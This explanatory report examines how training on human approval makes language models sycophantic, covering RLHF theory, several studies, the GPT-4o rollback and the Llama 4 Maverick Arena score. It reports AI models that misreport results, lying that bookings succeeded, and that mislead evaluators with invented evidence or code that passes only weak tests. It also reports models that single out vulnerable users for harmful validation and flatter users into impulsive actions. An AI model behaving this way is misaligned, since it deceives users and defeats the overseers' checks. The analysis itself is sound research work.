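Training on approval therefore need not produce flattery. The sign of the reward gap determines whether sycophancy rises or falls, and β determines by how much. Strong optimisation can also turn a modest majority of raters' choices into nearly all of the model's answers. With a gap of 0.5 and β at 0.1, 98% of the new model's answers would be sycophantic, even though raters chose the correction 38% of the time.

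### Too much of a good proxy

Approval can be a useful guide at first and a bad one later. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are good, 49% are poor, and 1% use a trick that raters like but that leaves the user worse off. Good answers have a reward and a true value of 1, poor answers have 0 for both, and trick answers have a reward of 2 but a true value of −1.

| | Share of trick answers | Average reward | Average true value |
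|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| β = 1 | 4% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| β = 0.5 | 12% | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| β = 0.25 | 52% | 1.51 | −0.04 |

Training on approval improves the model at first, mostly by replacing poor answers with good ones. With stronger optimisation, the model increasingly learns to win approval without giving better answers, and the quality of its answers falls while the reward keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation of a proxy. A developer who tracks only the reward sees steady progress and misses the decline.

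### When the reward favours agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version of the two-answer result. (They define β the other way round, so that a large β means strong optimisation.) Their version allows for the fact that some agreeing answers score higher than others. Let p be the share of the old model's answers that endorse a user's false belief, m₁ the average of e^(r/β) among those answers, and m₀ the same average among the rest. Training changes the share of endorsements by

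p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀.

In the example with strong optimisation, m₁ is e², or 7.39, and m₀ is 1. The formula gives a rise of 46 percentage points, from 30% to 76%.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), training has little to amplify in a model that rarely endorses false beliefs. If only 1% of the old answers were sycophantic, the same training would raise the share to 7%.

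Comparing average rewards reliably predicts the direction of change only when optimisation is weak, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing answers earn 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, earn 5. Agreeing answers average 0.5, half the reward for corrections. With very weak optimisation (β = 10), the share of agreeing answers falls from 30% to 29%. With stronger optimisation (β = 1), it rises to 71%, because training favours the charming answers.

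Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with the user higher than correction. They used questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to agree with the user and 64 with an instruction to correct her, then scored all 128 with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The figure was similar for three reward models of very different sizes.

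They also used best-of-N to test whether the gap predicts behaviour. In this method, a model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If 30% of answers are sycophantic and these always score highest, the chance of picking one is 1 − 0.7^N, or 76% when N is 4. If they always score lowest, the chance is 0.3^N, or less than 1% when N is 4. In the experiment, sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the average gap favoured agreement and fell on the others, as predicted. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than it had been before that training.

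The best-of-N result is less surprising because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. But Shapira and colleagues measured the gap on one model's answers and tested it on another's, so the gap did carry over between models.

The figure of 30% to 40% is less certain. The instructions to agree may also have made answers more encouraging, and the comparison did not control for length or strength of feeling. Some prompts contain no real mistake, such as one in which the user asks the model for its favourite colour and guesses blue. On most prompts, the reward models scored the correction higher.

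### Tracing the gap to people's choices

Sharma, Tong and colleagues had earlier looked for the gap in the preference data itself, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and a statistical model then estimated how each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices.

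Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. People also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal. These two preferences conflict when the user's belief is false, which may be why the reward gap favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others.

No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but optimisation can magnify an effect of that size. A preference of 56% to 44% implies a reward gap of 0.24. With β at 0.25, that gap would raise a 30% share of sycophantic answers to 53%.

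Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) behind Claude 2, a chatbot from 2023, on 266 common misconceptions. The model preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the user's mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was hard. They could not look anything up, and they did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so wanting to hear their own views confirmed can't fully explain their errors.

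Both of those findings concern data and models from 2023 or earlier. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) revisited the question with a stricter definition, counting agreement as sycophantic only where the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. An AI grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and it matched human judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate about 92% of the time.

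| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

(Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries and aims to capture diverse values.)

In the first two datasets, people chose the more agreeable of two answers about 59% of the time. Much of this preference is reasonable, because a good assistant should agree with a user who is right, and the gap for valid factual claims was 14 to 15 points in both. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally prefer agreement.

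The data could still train models to agree too readily. A reward model trained on many cases of deserved agreement may learn to reward agreement in general. Some of the preference was also for undeserved agreement. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and +3.4 in HH-RLHF, but −2.3 in Community Alignment.

Part of that difference may come from who does the rating. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training makes models more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the prompt's mistake. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so the large gap for invalid moral claims is consistent with this conjecture. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and the largest overall gap is in HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers had to choose as if they had written the requests.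 A better test would have both the people who wrote the prompts and independent raters judge the same pairs of answers.

### What other stages of training contribute

Developers normally begin with a base model that has learned to predict text. They then train it on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and after that on preferences. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 versions of open models from five families at different points in this process. The base models rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. When the objection named another answer, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

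The change had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, so preference training can't be its only cause. The example answers used in fine-tuning may be too accommodating. Sharma and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about Claude 2, which was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during that training. The others remained, which suggests that the preference model did not strongly penalise them.

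### More convincing without being more correct

A reward model can also favour answers that hide their mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness before and after RLHF. One model read passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about each, and argued for its choice. Another model wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, without knowing whether it came from before or after RLHF.

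The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people checked programs with only a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| What the reward came from | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people approved |
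|---|---|---|---|
| People's judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After a model was trained on people's judgements of arguments, evaluators choosing between two options did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests despite containing errors.

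This result is two years old and comes from models with about seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The evaluators also had little time, and might have caught the invented evidence if they'd had an hour. But people who rate chatbots in their ordinary work are often in a hurry too, and most won't have a reference answer to check against.

### Training on simulated users

Developers can also train models on users' own feedback, which costs less than hiring raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the user asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn bad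 ratings, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

In another task, simulated users talked about temptations such as drug use. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. The researchers then made most users reward sound advice, leaving only 2% who would reward harmful validation. The trained model gave appropriate answers to most users and harmful ones to the 2%, whom it could recognise from details in the conversation.

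This can happen because the formula for the optimum applies to each prompt separately. If harmful answers earn a higher reward with a few recognisable users, training increases harmful answers to those users, however the rest vote. The average rating can still look excellent. If a developer checked 100 random conversations, an average of two would be with susceptible users, and 13% of the time there would be none.

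Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often found no change in the trained models, and they found none when only 2% of users were susceptible. The tests did not include the kinds of conversation in which the models had learned to misbehave.

This experiment shows what training on bad feedback can produce, but not how often real feedback is bad in this way, because the researchers wrote the simulated users' characters and designed their feedback. They didn't run the study on people because it would have been expensive and potentially unethical.

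### Training on real users' hearts

A year later, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) described Meta's experiment on real users of its chatbot. The researchers used "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can attach to a message. They chose them partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This correlation concerns whether people return, not whether the chatbot helped them.

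Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get one. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

They then trained three versions of a larger model. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. The reward for hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive version 28% more.

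Meta assigned the versions at random, so we can attribute the increase to the new training. The increase was small in absolute terms. If the baseline received 100 hearts per 100,000 messages, the aggressive version would have received 128, and more than 99.8% of its messages would still have had none. We can't tell from the test how the users who received those messages felt.

As a side effect, the training made the chatbot's tone noticeably more bubbly, and strong optimisation produced repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" These worked much like the trick in the earlier example, because users often gave hearts to end a conversation warmly. The reward model also tended to give justified refusals low scores, because users rarely like being refused. Filtering such cases out of its training data made little difference.

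Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions trained for hearts, although the paper's introduction describes the gain in hearts as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Han and colleagues prefer the moderate version because helpfulness fell further in the aggressive one. The helpfulness score, which served as a check on approval, was also partly a measure of approval because it came from a reward model trained on raters' preferences.

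This experiment confirms with real users that training on approval can change a chatbot's manner and raise its ratings. Meta did not report finding the deliberate targeting of vulnerable people that Williams and colleagues had produced in simulation. But such targeting would be hard to detect from average scores, and the published results do not rule it out.

### Remedies and their measured effects

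The simplest remedy is to optimise less. Meta's moderate version kept about a third of the gain in hearts and lost less helpfulness. But weaker optimisation also reduces the benefit where the reward is right. In the two-answer example, when the reward favours sycophancy, raising β from 0.25 to 1 means that sycophantic answers rise to 41% instead of 76%. When the reward favours correction, they fall only to 21% instead of 5%.

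Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. They show that the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

λ = β ln(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the two-answer example this is 0.5, exactly the unfair advantage, and the share of sycophantic answers stays at 30%. The penalty prevents an increase but doesn't remove the sycophancy that was there before.

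They did not test the penalty by training a model. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a similar signal. The method needs a reliable way to detect when a response agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. A model could also learn to imply agreement in ways the detector misses.

Sharma and colleagues tried changing the reward model instead. They added a request for truthful answers before each conversation that the Claude 2 preference model scored. Selecting answers with this version led to less sycophancy than selecting with the ordinary one. They also tested how much better selection could reduce sycophancy on the hardest misconceptions, using a model instructed to be sycophantic. When the ordinary preference model selected each answer from 4,096 attempts, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic. With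 an ideal preference model that always ranked truthful answers highest, about 25% were, presumably because the sycophantic model had not produced a truthful answer to select.

In the simulations, Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour fell little even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training examples. Yet those models did better on standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

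Better preference data could reduce the problem at its source. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative raters and checking how often the data reward agreement with valid and invalid claims. The small gap in Community Alignment suggests that how people rate can matter. But the researchers analysed these datasets without training models on them, so their study doesn't show how much improving the data would help.

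If a developer replaces human raters with an AI judge, the judge's instructions can still favour sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B with rubrics for 20 values they had picked as likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy. Another AI model wrote the rubrics without any mention of sycophancy. The social harmony rubric nevertheless rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was wrong.

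For each value, the researchers compared a rubric that emphasised it with one that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time with the first kind of rubric and 36.9% with the second, compared with 37.9% for a neutral judge. The gap between the two rubrics grew from 0.3 points after ten steps to 3.0 points after 1,000. All 20 values showed a difference in the same direction, but values chosen at random gave mixed results. A badly worded rubric can therefore increase sycophancy, and a careful one can reduce it, though only by about one point here.

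Training can reward results that are checked without anyone's opinion, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. But the checks have to be thorough. Wen and colleagues rewarded a programming model for passing two tests when the problems had 34 on average, and it learned to pass simple tests without getting better at solving the problems. Many requests, such as for advice about a quarrel, have no such tests.

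Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, write that no one has yet established a fix during training, and cite two studies from 2026 in which carefully filtered data still produced sycophancy. They tested eight widely used models in ten-turn conversations with simulated users. Under sustained pressure, the models either gave in or, when told to put accuracy first, became cold and dismissive. A remedy that only penalises agreement could make this coldness worse. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore score a model's firmness about the facts separately from its response to the user's feelings, so that a kind correction can score well on both.

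### The case for preference training

Preference training became standard because it improved models. Sharma and colleagues cite 2022 research which found that RLHF improved answers as judged by people, and they say human feedback is clearly useful. Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, so comparisons can teach a model things that its developers would struggle to demonstrate. Comparisons also cover qualities such as tone and clarity, for which people's judgement is the right measure.

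Those gains in rated quality show greater approval, but they don't show whether the answers also became more accurate. Some of the evidence on sycophancy favours the defenders. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured fell, and the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, and selecting by reward made answers to those prompts more truthful.

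In Anthropic's test on potentially disempowering answers, selecting with a reward model made little difference, as the formula predicts when the reward gap is close to zero.

The defence is therefore strongest when optimisation is weak or moderate, because better answers can then outweigh a few that exploit the reward. It is weakest when raters can't check the answer, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where approval rose by 6 to 14 points but correctness barely changed. A developer can find out which case applies by testing the model on questions with known answers before and after preference training. If approval has risen but accuracy hasn't, the developer should find out what raters are responding to before training further.

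## Two releases shaped by approval: GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, OpenAI and Meta each had problems with a model they had shaped partly by users' approval. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and reversed the update within days because it had made the model too flattering. Meta advertised its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, with a high Arena score from a different version than the one it released. We can follow much of what happened through public statements by both companies and Arena.

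### What OpenAI changed in GPT-4o

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. In the year since GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff typically tested many small changes separately, then combined them into one model.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things.

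OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The combined changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose a candid answer earns 0.5 more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.2. If a team tests each change separately, the candid answer is still 0.3 ahead every time. With all three changes in place, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.1, and training starts to favour it.

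### The checks before launch

OpenAI ran several kinds of check on the update before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

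OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, but these mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of its release checks specifically tracked sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers were not explicitly told to look for sycophancy either, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

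OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to trust the good test results or the subjective doubts of some testers. It launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

The A/B test may have worked as designed, but it recorded no outcome that could distinguish flattery from sound advice. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, then judged it by the same kind of clicks, so a good result was likely whether or not the answers had improved.

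Measuring sycophancy in the same test could have taken only a few hundred replies. If 10% of the old version's replies were sycophantic and 20% of the new version's were, a random sample of about 200 replies from each would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Deciding which replies count as sycophantic is harder, because a grader has to know when the user deserved agreement.

### Four days in April

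OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Besides complimenting people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. It might, for example, have encouraged someone to send a furious resignation letter they had drafted. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become obsequious.

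One possible reason users liked the model in the test but complained about it after the launch is that average satisfaction can rise while some people have a much worse experience. Suppose users were satisfied with 80% of conversations before an update. If the update raises that rate to 82% for 95% of conversations but lowers it to 60% for the other 5%, the overall rate still rises, to 80.9%. A small test would show a slight improvement. But ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, so even a small share of bad conversations would produce many complaints after the launch. People may also have liked the flattery at first and then tired of it.

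OpenAI's account gives no figures from the A/B test or from the weekend after the launch, so we can't tell which explanation is right, or even whether average approval fell. But the complaints show that uncontrolled feedback can reveal a problem that a randomised test missed.

### How much the thumbs signal contributed

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its longer account, OpenAI named several changes and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

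Later summaries tend to simplify the story. For instance, *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on short-term feedback, specifically thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That is a plausible reading of the first statement, but the two statements together do not single out those ratings as the cause.

OpenAI could have tested this by training the same update again without the thumbs signal. If the sycophancy had disappeared, the signal must have been necessary to produce it in that combination, though it might have been harmless without the other changes. To separate the effects fully, OpenAI would need to train a separate version for each combination of changes. Three changes would require eight versions, and OpenAI listed more than three.

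### What OpenAI promised to check

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It promised to explain the known limitations of its updates and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

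These measures address the failure more directly than another promise in the first statement, which was to give heavy weight to users' *long-term* satisfaction. Long-term ratings should help when people grow tired of flattery or discover that advice was bad, but not when they never find out, like the Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and still gave above-average ratings.

A promise made in 2025 is not evidence that OpenAI or any other developer tested its 2026 models for sycophancy. Developers describe the safety testing of major models in system cards, so a buyer should check the card for the exact model on offer. A useful card would report how often the model wrongly agreed with users, how this compared with the previous version, and what result would have stopped the release. Since memory may worsen sycophancy, the developer should test the model both in new conversations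 and with a user's history loaded.

System cards may still miss updates like the one in April. OpenAI publishes them for big new launches, but it had expected this update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. It has since concluded that no launch is really small. A sycophancy test in the original system card would be of little use in judging a model whose personality had since changed five times.

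### The protests when GPT-4o was withdrawn

GPT-4o went back to its earlier behaviour and remained ChatGPT's default model until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and the protests resumed.

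*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. One person called it a partner in a creative business. Others objected mainly to losing the choice of model, which would be a reason to protest even if the replacement were just as good.

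The posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which had used the campaign's hashtag. They are good evidence that some people felt strongly attached to GPT-4o, but not of how common this was. OpenAI reported in January that 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If OpenAI had 500 million users, that would be 500,000 people. The percentage would be higher among subscribers, the only people who could choose the model after August.

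These users may have lost something valuable. They had spent months learning how to work with GPT-4o, and a model that scores better on tests may not suit the habits they had built. Wu (2026) makes this case in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, using a larger collection of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. People's reasons for keeping the model included value formed through long use and doubts about whether the replacement was adequate. OpenAI accepted part of this argument. It said that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

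The other reading is that flattery produced the attachment. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for a people-pleasing style. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to a model that took their side, even though it left them less willing to repair a quarrel. Someone who had spent a year with such a model could sincerely miss it without having benefited from it.

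Two facts complicate this second reading. OpenAI had already withdrawn the most flattering update in April, so the protesters were defending a version that OpenAI considered more balanced. And in Cheng and colleagues' tests on requests for advice, GPT-5 was among the models that endorsed users most often, so the protesters can't have disliked it simply because it had stopped agreeing with people.

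In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the protesters' claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran GPT-4o and two later models through 14 scripted conversations about emotional difficulties, five times each. An AI judge scored every reply out of ten.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

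The difference in empathy was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, its margin of error is 0.23 points either way, so GPT-5-mini is unlikely to have been much less empathetic by this judge's scores. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing danger. In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was also more willing to give advice that should have come from a professional.

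Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy, but their results don't establish this because they did not ask any users. People may have missed GPT-4o's humour, rhythm or way of writing, none of which the judge scored separately. The instructions also told every model to be warm, which could have hidden differences in their usual manner. And the researchers used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, where the version may have differed from the one in ChatGPT.

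Even sincere reports about GPT-4o could be about another model. Wu notes that, by September 2025, ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected. A person who thought GPT-4o had turned cold may have been reading a reply from GPT-5.

A randomised withdrawal would have been more informative than the protests. OpenAI could have randomly chosen which regular GPT-4o users lost access in February and which lost it three months later. If, after the first few weeks, those who lost it early were getting less creative work done or feeling lonelier than the others, that would support the first reading. If they were upset at first but soon did as well as the others, or better, that would favour the second. Both readings could also be true, since a model may help a user write a novel and also flatter her about her marriage.

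### Llama 4 Maverick on Arena

Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, three weeks before the GPT-4o update. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) praised the model's ratio of performance to cost and, in the same sentence, cited a score of 1,417 on Arena, then called LMArena. Meta disclosed that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", but it still combined the low cost of one model with the popularity of another.

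The table shows where the two versions ranked that month, as reported in The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

| Version | Arena rank |
|---|---|
| Experimental chat version | 2nd |
| Experimental chat version, adjusted for style | 5th |
| Released version | 32nd |

After people questioned the score, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder observed that its answers were consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered its rank by only three places, so these features don't seem to account for most of the gap between the two versions. The experimental version may also have had a more appealing tone or given better answers. We can't tell from the ranks alone, and they exaggerate the gap because many mid-table models had almost the same score.

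The votes for the experimental version were a fair measure of how much Arena's users liked it, but it was a mistake to treat its score as evidence about the model people could download. OpenAI, by contrast, had tested the update it released but had not measured the outcome that mattered.

The released version's low rank measures ability no better than the experimental version's high one. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combined seven benchmarks into an index and put Maverick ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a little behind DeepSeek's V3. Yet Maverick correctly answered only 28.1% of questions about stories 120,000 tokens long, compared with 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A law firm that wanted to search long contracts could not have learned of this weakness from either Arena rank.

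### What Meta and LMArena said afterwards

A Meta spokesperson said that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a version optimised for chat that "also performs well on LMArena". The news article quoting the spokesperson, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, said Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained its models on test questions. He attributed uneven quality in the released models to services that had not yet set them up properly.

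Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, was blunter in a later interview with the Financial Times. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was leaving to found his own company, so he was not neutral, but his account fits the known facts about the Arena score.

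LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and promised to update the rules. According to Willison, it also promised to add the released version to the site. A few weeks later, LMArena stated in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had always published results only for publicly available models. That is hard to reconcile with its listing of an experimental version that Meta had not released.

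It is unclear when the site closed this gap. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which includes changes from the summer of 2025, doesn't require developers to confirm that the tested and released models are the same. Arena's rules, updated on 30 April 2026, do require this for early releases, and they give the developer two weeks after the score is published to make the model public. These rules stop a company from advertising one model with another's score, but not from tuning a model for votes.

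### How much two cases can show

The GPT-4o case shows that a developer can run offline evaluations, expert tests and an A/B test and still release a sycophantic model. One way this can happen is that the release process measures user approval but doesn't check for flattery. Other developers can look for the same gap in their own process without waiting for more cases.

We can't estimate from either case how often such failures happen. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o and fully rolled back the April one. Even if those five were a random sample of all such updates, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 0.5% to 72%. But they aren't a random sample. We know about the April update because its flattery was obvious enough for users to complain. A milder change in the same direction might have pleased everyone and stayed in place.

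The same is true of Maverick. The Decoder thought it likely that other developers also tuned models for benchmarks, and Singh and colleagues showed that several could have done so through private tests on Arena. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to compare the tested and released versions of every model on the site, and run the same sycophancy test on every major update, including those that drew no complaints.

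## When a rating can stand in for a measured outcome

OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly because users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The company was using their approval as a surrogate for answer quality. Medical researchers have relied on surrogates for decades because waiting to see whether patients live longer is slow and expensive. They have worked out what a good surrogate has to do and have seen plausible ones fail badly.

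### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice gave the best-known definition of a surrogate, a measure that stands in for the real outcome. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, he required that a test for a difference between treatments on the surrogate should also be a valid test for a difference on the real outcome. For AI models, this means that if users rate models A and B equally, people must also do equally well with them, and if the ratings differ, the results must differ too.

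*Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four criteria for a valid surrogate. The treatment must affect the outcome, it must affect the surrogate, and the outcome must depend on the surrogate. The fourth criterion, which is the hardest to meet, is that the surrogate must account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. For ratings, this means that once we know how a user rated her model, also knowing which model she used should not help us predict how well she did.

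A correlation between surrogate and outcome is therefore not enough, as doctors learned from a trial of heart drugs. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these seemed dangerous because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Doctors expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to save lives.

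The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, it enrolled 1,498 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers gave encainide or flecainide to 755 of them and a placebo to the other 743. They stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of ten months, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high with the drugs. The risk of death from an abnormal heart rhythm was 3.6 times as high.

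The drugs suppressed the extra beats, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes, but they also caused fatal rhythm problems that a count of extra beats didn't capture. A doctor who judged the drugs by that count would have preferred them to the placebo.

### How ratings can pick the worse model

Ratings can fail in the same way. Suppose that a user's rating is the sum of how well she performed with the model, P, and how pleasant she found it, L:

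R = P + L.

Model A's users average 60 for performance and 20 for pleasantness, so its average rating is 80. Model B's users average 70 and 5, so its average rating is 75. The table shows three users of each model.

| | Performance | Pleasantness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 50, 60, 70 | 20 | 70, 80, 90 |
| **Model B** | 60, 70, 80 | 5 | 65, 75, 85 |

Among users of the same model, those who perform one point better also rate the model one point higher. Across all six users, ratings and performance still correlate at 0.66. Yet A's ratings are 5 points higher than B's, even though people perform 10 points better with B.

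A user who gives a rating of 80 performed at 60 if she used model A, but at 75 if she used model B. We can't tell how well she did from her rating unless we also know which model she used, so here the ratings fail Prentice's hardest criterion.

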